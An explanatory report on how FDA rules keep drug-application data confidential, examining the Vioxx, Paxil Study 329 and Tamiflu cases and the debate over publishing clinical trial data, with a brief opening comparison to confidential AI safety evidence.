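# FDA protection of trade secrets in drug applications and the push for data transparency

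## What companies file with the FDA and which rules keep it secret

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. To apply, the company submits a very large file of test data. FDA scientists read the file, publish their own conclusions along with some supporting material, and keep most of the rest confidential. Researchers, journalists and some regulators have fought for decades to make these files public, arguing that doctors and patients need the evidence. Companies respond that competitors would copy the costly work in them.

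A similar dispute has begun over artificial intelligence. Recent AI safety laws deal with the evidence, such as test results, risk assessments and incident reports, that developers produce about the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The dispute is over whether this evidence should stay confidential when a company gives it to a regulator. How far the long experience with drugs settles that question depends largely on what a drug file contains, because the law protects some of its contents far more firmly than others.

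### The contents of a marketing application

To seek approval for a drug, a company or institution, called the sponsor, submits a marketing application to the FDA. For most drugs this is a new drug application (NDA), and for biological products such as vaccines it is a biologics license application (BLA). The section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Content and format of an NDA* lists what an NDA must contain.

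The manufacturing section describes how the sponsor synthesizes and purifies the active substance, the product's other ingredients, the factory's equipment and process controls, and the tests each batch has to pass. Another section covers the animal and laboratory studies, including studies of toxicity, cancer and effects on reproduction. For each controlled trial in people, the sponsor supplies the results, the statistical analysis and the protocol, which is the plan for whom to enroll and what to measure. For trials it stopped early or never analyzed in detail, the sponsor supplies the protocol and a brief account of what happened. The sponsor must also combine all the safety information, break it down by sex, age and race, and explain why the benefits exceed the risks.

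Disputes over secrecy often involve two kinds of document in the clinical part. A clinical study report is the full report of one trial written for regulators, often thousands of pages long with its attachments. Participant-level data are the records of each person in the trial, not totals and averages. The NDA contains tables of these data. The safety updates that follow it, the first due four months after filing, include the individual case forms of patients who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event. The file also grows to include letters and notes of discussions between the sponsor and the agency.

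The file is also meant to be complete. A sponsor must report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored, plus any other pertinent information it has obtained from any source. In the preamble to its 1985 rules, *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, the FDA explained that it may refuse an application that omits a study without explanation. Medical journals have no such power over the companies that send them articles. FDA reviewers can therefore see trials that no doctor outside the agency has read about, and the argument over secrecy is largely about this difference in access.

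### Two classes of business secret

FDA rules divide business secrets into trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Section 20.61 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 20.61), the collected rules of federal agencies, defines both. The eCFR's *Public Information*, the government's continuously updated online text of the FDA's disclosure rules, gives the wording in force in August 2026.

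A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a business uses to make, prepare, compound or process goods, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The rule also requires a direct relationship between the secret and the productive process. General trade secret law in the United States has no such requirement and can cover a customer list, which the FDA places in the second class.

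That second class, confidential commercial information, is valuable information that a company uses in its business, that is of a type "customarily held in strict confidence", and that its owner does not disclose to any member of the public. The definition depends mostly on what is habitually kept private, not on whether release would harm the company or whether the information bears on anybody's safety. If an industry always keeps a certain kind of document private, that habit helps qualify the document for protection, which is awkward because the habit is what critics object to.

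Five sample items show how the definitions sort a file in practice.

| Item in the file | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The solvents, temperatures and order of steps for making the active ingredient | Trade secret | It is a process with a direct link to production. |
| Last year's production volume and sales to each distributor | Confidential commercial information | It is valuable and normally private, but nobody makes the drug with it. |
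| An unpublished clinical study report | Confidential commercial information, on the FDA's usual approach | It records what the drug did to people, and the sponsor has kept it private. Critics dispute this classification. |
| Reports of adverse reactions, with names removed | Neither | FDA rules open these to the public after approval. |
| The name of a trial participant | Neither | It is not business information, though a separate privacy rule (21 CFR 20.63) keeps it out of any release. |

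The third row matters most. A clinical study report is hard to describe as a trade secret in the FDA sense, because it would show a competitor whether the drug works but not how to manufacture it. It may still contain a passage about a formula or an unannounced business plan. When a document mixes protected and disclosable material, the rules require the FDA to remove the protected passages, mark where and how much it removed, note the exemption it relied on, and release the rest. The FDA may withhold the whole document only if the two kinds of material are too intertwined to separate, or if releasing the disclosable part would compromise the protected part.

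Complaints about the second class extend to food. In *US FDA's handling of commercial information may be harming food safety*, Robertson (2026) reported that advocates believe the agency misapplies trade secret law during outbreaks of foodborne illness and withholds information as basic as company names.

### Exemption 4 and how a request works

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must presume that records are open and can withhold them only under one of nine exemptions, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025). Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential. In a 2019 ruling quoted by the law firm Finnegan (2022), the Supreme Court held that "confidential" covers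 at least information that the owner keeps private and gave the government under an assurance of privacy.

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information from a requester but does not require it to. Any prohibition on disclosure has to come from another source.

When a researcher requests a clinical study report, the FDA has 20 working days to say whether it will comply, though it can extend that time for large or complicated requests. The sponsor may already have designated parts of the file as exempt from disclosure, either when it filed or soon after. This designation lasts ten years and gives the sponsor a right to be consulted, but marking a page "confidential" does not oblige the FDA to treat it that way. If the agency thinks it may have to release the report, it notifies the sponsor, which has ten working days to object with reasons. If the agency rejects the objections, it sends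 the sponsor a copy of the documents as it proposes to release them and waits another five working days so that the sponsor can ask a federal court to block the release. If the agency denies the request and the researcher sues, the FDA requires the sponsor to join the case and defend the secrecy of its records. A sponsor that doesn't join risks a finding that it has waived the exemption.

Neither the sponsor nor the FDA has to justify keeping a record secret until someone requests it. During the 1985 rulemaking, one commenter objected that the FDA's definition of confidential safety and effectiveness data was too broad, and proposed that sponsors list the records they considered confidential, with reasons that the agency could forward to a requester. The FDA declined, saying that sponsors would have to index large numbers of records whose status no one would ever dispute, and that its own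 staff already had a heavy load of requests. The burden was presumably real, but the decision also meant that a requester usually begins without knowing what the file contains or why any part of it is secret.

### The Trade Secrets Act and section 301(j)

One law that prohibits disclosure is the Trade Secrets Act, a 1948 criminal statute now codified at 18 U.S.C. 1905. It applies to federal officers and employees who disclose information from their official work "to any extent not authorized by law", according to the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021). The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists the protected information, which includes trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, apparatus, confidential statistical data, and the amount or source of a firm's income, profits or losses. The act therefore covers much more than trade secrets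 as the FDA defines them. Offenders face up to a year in prison.

The words "not authorized by law" mean that an employee who releases information commits no crime if some other law authorizes the release. Most of the argument about what the FDA could publish is about what counts as authorization.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gives the FDA most of its powers, contains a second, narrower prohibition in section 301(j) (21 U.S.C. 331(j)). That section forbids a person to exploit or reveal information acquired under the act about a method or process entitled to trade secret protection, except for disclosure within the department and to the courts. An archived FDA guidance slide lists it with FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act among the statutes that govern disclosure. Under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the FDA may share information protected by section 301(j)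 with another federal department only as that section allows.

On an ordinary reading, the phrase "method or process" in section 301(j) covers a recipe for making a drug but not a count of heart attacks in a trial. The FDA can rewrite its own regulations but not a statute, so it cannot remove the section's protection for manufacturing secrets by itself. The section probably protects clinical results much less.

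### What 21 CFR 314.430 releases, and when

The FDA's regulation 21 CFR 314.430, not the statutes, sets a timetable for disclosing each part of a drug file. The 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the stages under *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an application*, and the FDA tightened the first stage in 2008.

The FDA at first keeps even the existence of an application secret. Before 2008, it could acknowledge an application once it had sent the sponsor an "approvable letter", which meant that it expected to approve the drug if the sponsor resolved certain problems. The FDA's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) replaced that letter with the complete response letter, which explains why the agency cannot approve an application in its present form, and delayed the first acknowledgment until approval or tentative approval. The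 agency had also considered letting itself acknowledge an application after a complete response letter unless the sponsor said that the application was not yet public. Six commenters backed the stricter rule, and one preferred the alternative. One opponent of disclosure warned that it could hurt makers of generic drugs, who race each other to market. The FDA chose the stricter rule, citing the risk of accidental disclosure, the paperwork, and its long-standing presumption that the existence of an unapproved application is confidential commercial information.

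The presumption that companies customarily keep an application's filing strictly confidential is hard to reconcile with how they behave. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, described research on this point in *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*. Companies themselves announced almost 90 percent of the applications filed between 2010 and 2016, in press releases or filings with the financial regulator, typically within a week. This finding covers only the fact that an application was filed, not its contents.

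Even when the public knows about an application, the FDA does not release its data before approval. The only exception is that the FDA commissioner may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a specific pending issue, for example at an open advisory committee meeting. Similar rules cover applications to begin testing a drug in people. Under 21 CFR 312.130 (reproduced on FindLaw), the FDA does not even confirm that such an application exists unless someone has already disclosed its existence.

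Approval opens part of the file. The public may then see:

- a summary of the safety and effectiveness data, which the regulation expressly distinguishes from the full reports of the investigations;
- trial protocols, unless the sponsor shows that they contain trade secrets or confidential commercial information;
- reports of adverse reactions and complaints, without names;
- the list of active ingredients;
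- correspondence between the FDA and the sponsor about the application, subject to the general exemptions.

The full safety and effectiveness data become available later, on request, if the sponsor gives up seeking approval, if the FDA rejects or withdraws the drug and the appeals are over, or if the agency determines that the product is not a new drug. For a successful drug, the data become available when the FDA approves the first generic copy, or could have approved one if anyone had applied. Congress set this rule in the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984. How long it takes to reach that date depends on patents and data exclusivity (a period in which competitors may not rely on the sponsor's tests). In each of these cases, the sponsor can still argue that "extraordinary circumstances" justify continued secrecy.

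The regulation bars disclosure of manufacturing methods, production and sales figures, and quantitative formulas unless they are already public, or the sponsor has abandoned the product and the information no longer counts as a trade secret or confidential commercial information.

The regulation keeps clinical data secret only as long as they could help a rival reach the market. That cutoff is sensible for protecting commercial interests but close to the worst one available for patients, because the data stay secret while the drug is newest and doctors have the least experience with it. The parallel rule for biological products, 21 CFR 601.51, allows more disclosure on paper, making all safety and effectiveness data available once the FDA grants a license.

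In practice, the most useful thing the public receives is the FDA's own analysis. The agency must now post online the drug's label, postmarketing safety reports, and the "action package", a set of review documents that includes its scientists' assessments. CSPI's *Now is the time to act on 32 FDA transparency reforms* counts this mandatory publication among the important gains of recent decades. It also presents 32 further reforms listed by Irene Ulrich and Peter Lurie, 17 of which had already appeared in a 2017 report and remained undone. An FDA review can be detailed and frank, but it is only the agency's account of the data, and an outside scientist who doubts that account cannot rerun the analysis from it.

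### How the 1974 rules turned a permission into a promise

Exemption 4 allows the FDA to withhold confidential commercial information, but agency officials routinely say they must. In *The Origins of "Confidential Commercial Information" at the FDA* (2024), C. Joseph Ross Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, of Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, traced this position to its source.

In 1974, when the FDA wrote its first full set of rules for applying FOIA, it had to decide how to handle information covered by Exemption 4. It looked to the Trade Secrets Act, under which unlawful disclosure can lead to prison. The agency concluded that it could not lawfully disclose such information even where disclosure would serve the public interest or protect public health, according to passages quoted in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *The FDA and 'Confidential Commercial Information'* (2024). It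 therefore wrote a rule that withheld everything the exemption covered. The FDA "effectively tied its own hands", according to the article as quoted in Craven's *Experts explore strategies to improve FDA's disclosure of confidential commercial info* (2024).

The promise remains in one sentence of 21 CFR 20.61, under which trade secrets and confidential commercial information "are not available for public disclosure". It also weakens a more recent reform. Since 2022 the FDA's general policy, in 21 CFR 20.20, has been to withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by an exemption, or if the law prohibits release. If the agency believes the Trade Secrets Act prohibits releasing any confidential commercial information, it can withhold that information on the second ground without considering harm.

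Five years after the 1974 rules, the Supreme Court undercut their reasoning. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), it held that a regulation can provide the authorization the Trade Secrets Act requires if it has the force of law and rests on power Congress gave the agency. The FDA could therefore write a rule permitting a class of disclosures, and employees who followed it would be acting lawfully. Daval and Kesselheim propose that the agency first rescind the blanket promise and then, after public comment, adopt a rule allowing immediate release of information that could substantially affect public health. Their examples include safety and efficacy data on marketed products and details of manufacturing capacity during a drug shortage. They also want the agency to agree with the Department of Justice on the limits of the criminal statute. They say that prosecuting an employee who followed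 an official disclosure policy would be unprecedented.

Their case looks strong for clinical data and somewhat weaker for anything that touches the manufacturing process, where section 301(j) applies regardless of the FDA's own rules. It is most open to challenge on whether Congress gave the FDA power to authorize these releases. *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, an article in the *California Law Review*, also concludes that the agency can publish trial data without new legislation while protecting legitimate trade secrets. Still, a sponsor with a valuable drug would have strong reason to contest that power in court, and Daval and Kesselheim concede that the FDA might find the cost of such litigation prohibitive even if it won. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Kesselheim told Craven that a new disclosure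 policy might face closer scrutiny as a result, but that a well-justified one should survive. He also said that a former commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, had shown interest in some transparency proposals in 2017, but that the agency had not followed up.

### The FDA's own case for confidentiality

Barclay Butler, the FDA's deputy commissioner for operations, presents the agency's current defense of its practice in *Why Protecting Confidential Information is Key to the FDA's "Gold Standard"*. He begins by saying that FOIA favors disclosure, but the Trade Secrets Act and the Privacy Act require confidentiality, and an employee who gets it wrong may face criminal liability. This accurately describes an individual employee's position, but it is an incomplete defense of the policy because it leaves out the agency's power to change what the law authorizes.

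Butler's main policy argument is that companies would lose their incentive to innovate if the FDA could not protect their formulas and manufacturing processes, any one of which can represent decades of research and billions of dollars. Hardly anyone disagrees about manufacturing secrets, and the reformers above would protect them too. The argument needs more support when he extends it to confidential commercial information, which he describes as information that gives a company a competitive edge and "would cause substantial harm if disclosed". That is a stricter test than the one in 21 CFR 20.61, which does not mention harm. His examples include financial data, customer lists, marketing strategies and employee records, but not clinical trial results, the part of the file that researchers most want.

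He also argues that confidentiality allows companies to share their most sensitive data with the government. This would be a strong argument if filing were voluntary, as when a company reports a problem that no rule requires it to disclose. But a sponsor cannot lawfully sell a drug without submitting its trial data. Publication might lead companies to develop fewer drugs, which is the incentive argument again, but it would not reduce the data the FDA receives on the drugs they do submit.

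Butler's remaining arguments are narrower. Patients and doctors who report adverse events need to know that their identities are safe, FDA scientists need room to disagree before the agency decides, and investigators need to protect their methods and sources. These needs justify removing particular names or passages, or withholding particular internal memos, but they don't justify withholding a sponsor's trial results once the names are removed. Butler adds that a leak of FDA information could make a stock soar or plummet in seconds, so the agency bars its staff from trading on what they know or tipping off others. The danger he describes comes from some investors learning a result before the rest, and publishing it to everyone at once would remove that advantage. His argument therefore supports strict rules for staff more than it supports keeping the data closed.

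## What unpublished trial data concealed about Vioxx, Paxil and Tamiflu

Critics who want the FDA to open its clinical files rely heavily on the cases of the painkiller Vioxx, the antidepressant Paxil and the influenza drug Tamiflu. Researchers eventually obtained data on each drug that doctors had not seen in medical journals, and those data made the drug look worse. But the reasons doctors lacked the information differed. A company can leave a trial unpublished or describe it misleadingly, and the FDA can fail to disclose data it holds. Opening the agency's files would help most where its own nondisclosure was the main problem, so it matters who knew what about each drug.

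### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 and promoted it as safer than aspirin. Vioxx brought in about $2 billion a year, according to *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*.

Merck's VIGOR trial, which appeared in 2000, gave doctors an early warning about Vioxx. About 8,000 people took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Those on Vioxx had 2.38 times the risk of a cardiovascular event, according to a graph that Karha and Topol reprinted in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine* from a 2001 journal article. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, the difference could have meant either that Vioxx harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it. A 2004 meta-analysis, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, later made the second explanation hard to believe. In observational studies, naproxen appeared to reduce heart attacks by only about 14 percent, far too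 little to account for the difference. The same analysis pooled the randomized trials in the order they became available. By the end of 2000 they already showed 2.3 times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on the comparison treatments, though this was based on only 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients.

Trials against placebo avoid the problem with naproxen, and Merck had run many of them, some unpublished. In November 2004 the company's chief executive told a Senate committee that its combined randomized trials had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between Vioxx and placebo until the last trial, which Merck had just halted. Medical Xpress (2009) recounted this testimony when it reported on a study by Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues that checked the claim. Ross's team pooled participant-level data from 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 participants,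 and examined what the data from all trials completed by each of several successive dates would have shown. They counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots.

| Data available by | Rate on Vioxx compared with placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 times | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 times | 1.00 to 1.96 |
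| April 2002 | 1.39 times | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 times | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The result reached the usual threshold of statistical significance in June 2001, which the team put at nearly three and a half years before Merck withdrew the drug. A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the analysis used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions. Everyone on the team was or had been a consultant for people suing Merck. The team also counted events that trial investigators had reported, whereas the chief executive had spoken of confirmed events, so the two claims do not directly contradict each other. Repeatedly testing accumulating data also raises the chance of finding a fluke. Still, a fluke would be expected to fade as more trials were added, and the excess did not, so by 2001 there was at least a good reason to investigate further.

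*The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* says that the FDA held the data containing this signal and that outside experts learned of the evidence only through litigation. The claim about outside experts seems right for the pooled placebo data but too strong for the heart risk in general, since anyone could read about VIGOR. The FDA was worried too. According to Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, a trial to investigate the risk was proposed but never conducted. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial of whether it prevented colon polyps found more cardiovascular events among patients taking the drug, and then faced thousands of lawsuits.

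*The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* cites a range of 88,000 to 140,000 serious cardiac events from Vioxx, and an FDA official's estimate that tens of thousands of people died. Such figures come from applying an estimated extra risk to the number of people who took the drug, not from counting individual cases, and they cover its whole time on the market. Publishing the data in mid-2001 could have prevented only the harm that came later, and only if doctors had acted on it, but even a modest fraction of the total would be a great many people.

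Of the three drugs, Vioxx offers the best evidence that FDA secrecy itself did damage, because the agency had data that could have alerted outsiders and did not share it. The FDA also had the staff to analyze the data and the power to act, but it left the drug on sale. Secrecy made this failure worse by preventing anyone else from noticing it.

### Paxil and Study 329

Paxil (paroxetine) was already approved as an antidepressant for adults when its maker, SmithKline Beecham, tested it in teenagers. Study 329 enrolled 275 depressed adolescents aged 12 to 18 between 1994 and 1997. For eight weeks, 93 took Paxil, 95 took the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 took a placebo. The company became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000.

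In 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* that Paxil was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents. According to Doshi's *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (2015), an FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 judged it a "failed trial" because neither Paxil nor the comparison drug had beaten placebo by a statistically significant margin. That year, American doctors wrote more than two million Paxil prescriptions for children and adolescents. The FDA had never approved the drug for them, though doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for other uses.

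Outside researchers were able to examine the trial in full through an initiative called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT). In 2013, its founders asked companies to publish their unpublished trials and correct misleading reports, and said that independent researchers would do so if the companies did not. GSK did not offer to correct the Study 329 article, maintaining that it reflected the honest views of the investigators, but it gave a team of outside researchers access to the data. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the data following the protocol that the company had written before the trial began.

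#### Whether the drug worked

The protocol's two main measures of success were the change in each patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, and the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or fell to 8 or below. Scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on Paxil, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference from placebo that would matter to a patient, but the difference for Paxil was 1.6. About 67 percent of patients responded on Paxil, compared with 55 percent on placebo, and chance could easily explain this difference too (P=0.27 across the three groups).

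The 2001 article nevertheless reported significant benefits on four measures, none of which appeared in the protocol or its amendments. In its own report of the trial, the company attributed these measures to an analysis plan it had drawn up about two months before anyone learned which treatment each patient had received. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it.

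On the main measures, the reanalysis agreed with the figures in the company's report. The journal's editors defended the article on similar grounds, arguing that it contained no inaccuracies and included the negative findings in a table, according to *The rules of retraction*. A skeptical reader could therefore have seen from the article itself that Paxil had failed its main tests. This part of the problem lay in what the article selected and emphasized, and releasing more data would have helped mainly by making that selection harder to defend.

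#### Whether it was safe

The evidence of harm was harder to find in print, as the counts from the three accounts of the trial show.

| Count | 2001 article | Company's clinical study report | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior, Paxil (of 93) | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| The same, imipramine (of 95) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The same, placebo (of 87) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All adverse events, Paxil | 265 | 338 | 481 |
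| All adverse events, placebo | 207 | 277 | 330 |

Keller and colleagues tabulated only the kinds of event that affected at least 5 percent of patients. They also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness, which were common on placebo and so diluted the difference between Paxil and placebo. The company's coding system recorded most suicidal events as "emotional lability", a phrase that few doctors would read as a warning about suicide. Le Noury's team used a standard medical dictionary, which kept closer to the investigators' original words, and included events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug. With these changes, they counted 103 psychiatric events on Paxil and 24 on placebo.

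Much of this was visible in the clinical study report and its appendices, which GSK had put on its website. The team also wanted the original case forms, and GSK supplied about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop so cumbersome that in effect only one person could do the work. The team checked the forms of 93 patients, mostly those who had dropped out, and found at least 1,000 pages missing. For the 31 Paxil patients in that group, the forms recorded 159 adverse events, while the company's listing had 136. Whoever copied the forms into the listing had missed about one event in seven, which a reader of a summary could not have detected.

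The reanalysis also has weaknesses. David Healy, one of its authors, had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in lawsuits about Paxil, and another, Jon Jureidini, had done paid work for a law firm suing over Study 329. The team ran no statistical tests on harms and acknowledged that others might classify some cases differently, especially three of the suicidal ones. The gap between eleven patients and two is large, but both counts are small.

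Keller and colleagues replied that methods for analyzing adverse events had improved in the 15 years since publication, so it was no surprise that someone could now improve on their work, and that calling the trial misreported was "pejorative and wrong". Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* quoted this reply and outside psychiatrists, including Mark Olfson of Columbia University, who said that the evidence as a whole still supported this class of antidepressants for adolescents. Newer methods may excuse some of the coding, but they don't explain the four measures missing from the protocol. GSK told Quartz that the reanalysis did not affect patient safety, because the increased risk of suicidality was already widely known. The risk was widely known by 2015, since the label had carried a prominent warning since 2004, but it was not when doctors were writing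 two million prescriptions a year.

#### The other trials, and what followed

GSK had run at least five trials of Paxil in children and adolescents and published only this one, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company for fraud, alleging that it had suppressed data from at least four trials (Dyer, 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*). His evidence included a leaked internal memo that recommended managing the release of unfavorable data to limit the commercial damage. GSK settled within months for $2.5 million. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data through posters, letters to doctors and meetings, though few prescribers are likely to have pieced together a drug's record from posters. She said GSK settled to avoid the cost of a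 long lawsuit.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve federal charges and claims about several drugs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, the company agreed to plead guilty to misbranding Paxil with labeling that was false and misleading about its use in patients under 18. The government's claim that GSK had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article remained an allegation.

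The article is still in print. The journal issued an expression of concern about it in September 2025, shortly after George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of young people who died by suicide, sued to force a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) noted that other publications had cited the article 451 times. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had not shown that a journal article was a consumer good under the local law he relied on. The journal's review was still pending, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

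Selective publication caused most of the harm in the Paxil case, but the FDA's silence also contributed. The agency's disclosure rules make files public mainly on approval, and it never approved Paxil for adolescents. The public therefore had no right to see the FDA reviewer's opinion when it would have been most useful.

### Published antidepressant trials compared with the FDA's reviews

Paxil became famous because so much went wrong, so it is poor evidence of how often such problems occur. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) provides better evidence. Erick Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues took the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

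The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that in the team's opinion conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48, or 94 percent, appeared successful. The FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 trials, or 51 percent, positive. The published articles overstated the drugs' effect by about a third on average, and by between 11 and 69 percent for individual drugs.

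Each of the drugs still did better than placebo when Turner's team used the FDA's figures, so leaving trials unpublished had exaggerated a real benefit. The team could not tell how many of the unpublished trials companies had never submitted to journals and how many journals had rejected. The distinction makes little difference to patients, but it matters somewhat for policy because punishing companies would not stop journals from favoring positive results.

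Turner's comparison is also evidence that FDA disclosure works where it exists. His team could correct the journals because the agency had released its reviews of approved drugs. Such releases reveal unpublished trials while exposing few of the sponsor's manufacturing secrets. They are less useful for uses the FDA never approved, such as antidepressants for children. When researchers led by Whittington added unpublished data on antidepressants for children, the balance of benefit and risk turned potentially unfavorable for every drug they studied except fluoxetine (Prozac), according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

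### Tamiflu

Governments spent a great deal of public money on Tamiflu (oseltamivir) to prepare for an influenza pandemic, relying on claims that depended on unpublished data. By 2009 the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth. The Department of Health and Human Services said the drug would reduce hospital admissions and save lives, and other agencies in the United States, Europe and Australia said it would reduce complications such as pneumonia. Doshi and colleagues traced most of these claims, and perhaps all, to a single 2003 article that pooled ten trials run by the manufacturer, Roche.

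The FDA knew about the same trials and disagreed. It had approved Tamiflu in 1999 but required a statement on the label that the drug had not been shown to reduce complications, and it cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. Yet the FDA never publicly challenged its parent department, Health and Human Services, for making claims about the drug that the FDA had rejected.

#### From the first request to the full reports

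A group from the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, tried to work out who was right. While updating an earlier review in 2009, the group asked Roche for the data behind the ten trials. Roche declined in October because another team was starting a similar analysis. It also offered a confidentiality agreement that would have kept both the data and the agreement's existence secret. The reviewers refused to sign because they intended to publish their findings.

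In December 2009, after the reviewers had aired their doubts in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, Roche promised there to release "full study reports" for the ten Tamiflu trials within days. It sent about 3,200 pages, which were only part of the reports. Over the next year and a half, Roche justified sending nothing more by citing patient confidentiality and intellectual property, questioning whether the reviewers were independent, and complaining that they copied journalists into their emails. By April 2011 it maintained that the reviewers had all the detail they needed and that judging a drug's benefits and risks was a job for regulators.

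Some of Roche's requests were fair, such as asking to see the group's plan of analysis before releasing reports on further trials. This guards against searching the data for a desired result, and the reviewers agreed and sent the plan. The claim that regulators had already done the job was weaker than it sounded, since the European Medicines Agency lacked the full reports of at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. The group learned this from tens of thousands of pages it obtained from the agency through a freedom of information request.

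The documents changed the reviewers' view of the drug. The reviewers found serious adverse events in trials whose published articles had mentioned none, and one set of results that had taken ten years to appear. They decided to switch this review from journal articles to clinical study reports.

The *BMJ* campaigned for Roche to release the data. Its editor wrote to a member of Roche's board in *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data* (Godlee, 2012), pointing out that the British government had commissioned the review. In April 2013, more than three years after the first request, Roche offered access to all 74 of its Tamiflu trials. It would send the reports in stages, after editing them to protect patients' identities and legitimate commercial interests, according to *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials* (Cohen, 2013).

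#### What the reports showed

By 2014 the group had 107 clinical study reports on Tamiflu and GSK's similar drug, Relenza (zanamivir). *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) formally analyzed 46 trials, 20 of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants and 26 of Relenza with 14,628. The main results for Tamiflu in adults were modest.

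| Outcome | Effect of Tamiflu compared with placebo |
|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | 16.8 hours shorter (6.3 days instead of 7) |
| Admission to hospital | No significant difference |
| Serious complications | No significant difference |
| Pneumonia, as reported without verification | One fewer case per 100 people treated |
| Nausea | One extra case per 28 people treated |
| Vomiting | One extra case per 22 people treated |
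| Symptomatic influenza, when taken as a preventive | One fewer case per 33 people |

The pneumonia result disappeared in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. None of the trials had defined pneumonia, so the reviewers concluded that the trials could not settle whether Tamiflu prevents complications. The estimated effect on hospital admissions was close to zero, but the data were compatible with an increase or decrease of nearly one percentage point, which would matter in a pandemic.

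Defenders of the stockpiles can reasonably point out that most people in the trials were not very ill, while governments bought the drug largely for those who would be. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* recommended keeping stockpiles for severe cases because observational studies consistently linked Tamiflu to fewer deaths among severely ill patients, though it conceded that no randomized trials could be pooled to test this. Observational studies can mislead if the patients who receive a drug differ from those who do not. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend Tamiflu after the review, according to a timeline published by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine.

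*The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* says that governments have likely wasted billions of dollars stockpiling ineffective influenza treatments. This goes further than the Cochrane results, which show that Tamiflu has a small benefit and leave open its value in severe illness. A safer conclusion is that governments spent the money based on claims that nobody outside Roche and the regulators could check.

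FDA secrecy explains little of this. The agency's conclusion was on the label, where any government buyer could have read it. Outsiders lacked the evidence to decide between that conclusion and the more favorable claims in the 2003 article until they got it from Roche and the European regulator. If the FDA had published the reports it held in 1999, the dispute might have ended before anyone built a stockpile.

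### Registers, the 2007 law and the campaigns

The first substantial remedy came from the 2004 settlement of the Paxil lawsuit, as part of which GSK set up a public online register with summaries of its trial results. The register soon exposed a problem with GSK's diabetes drug Avandia. Analyses between 2005 and 2007 found increasing signs of harm to the heart, and according to Doshi and colleagues, the public release of unpublished results was critical to finding them. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010.

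The Avandia case also shows that opening FDA files cannot reveal data a company withheld from the agency. In the 2012 settlement, GSK agreed to plead guilty to failing to report certain safety data on the drug to the FDA.

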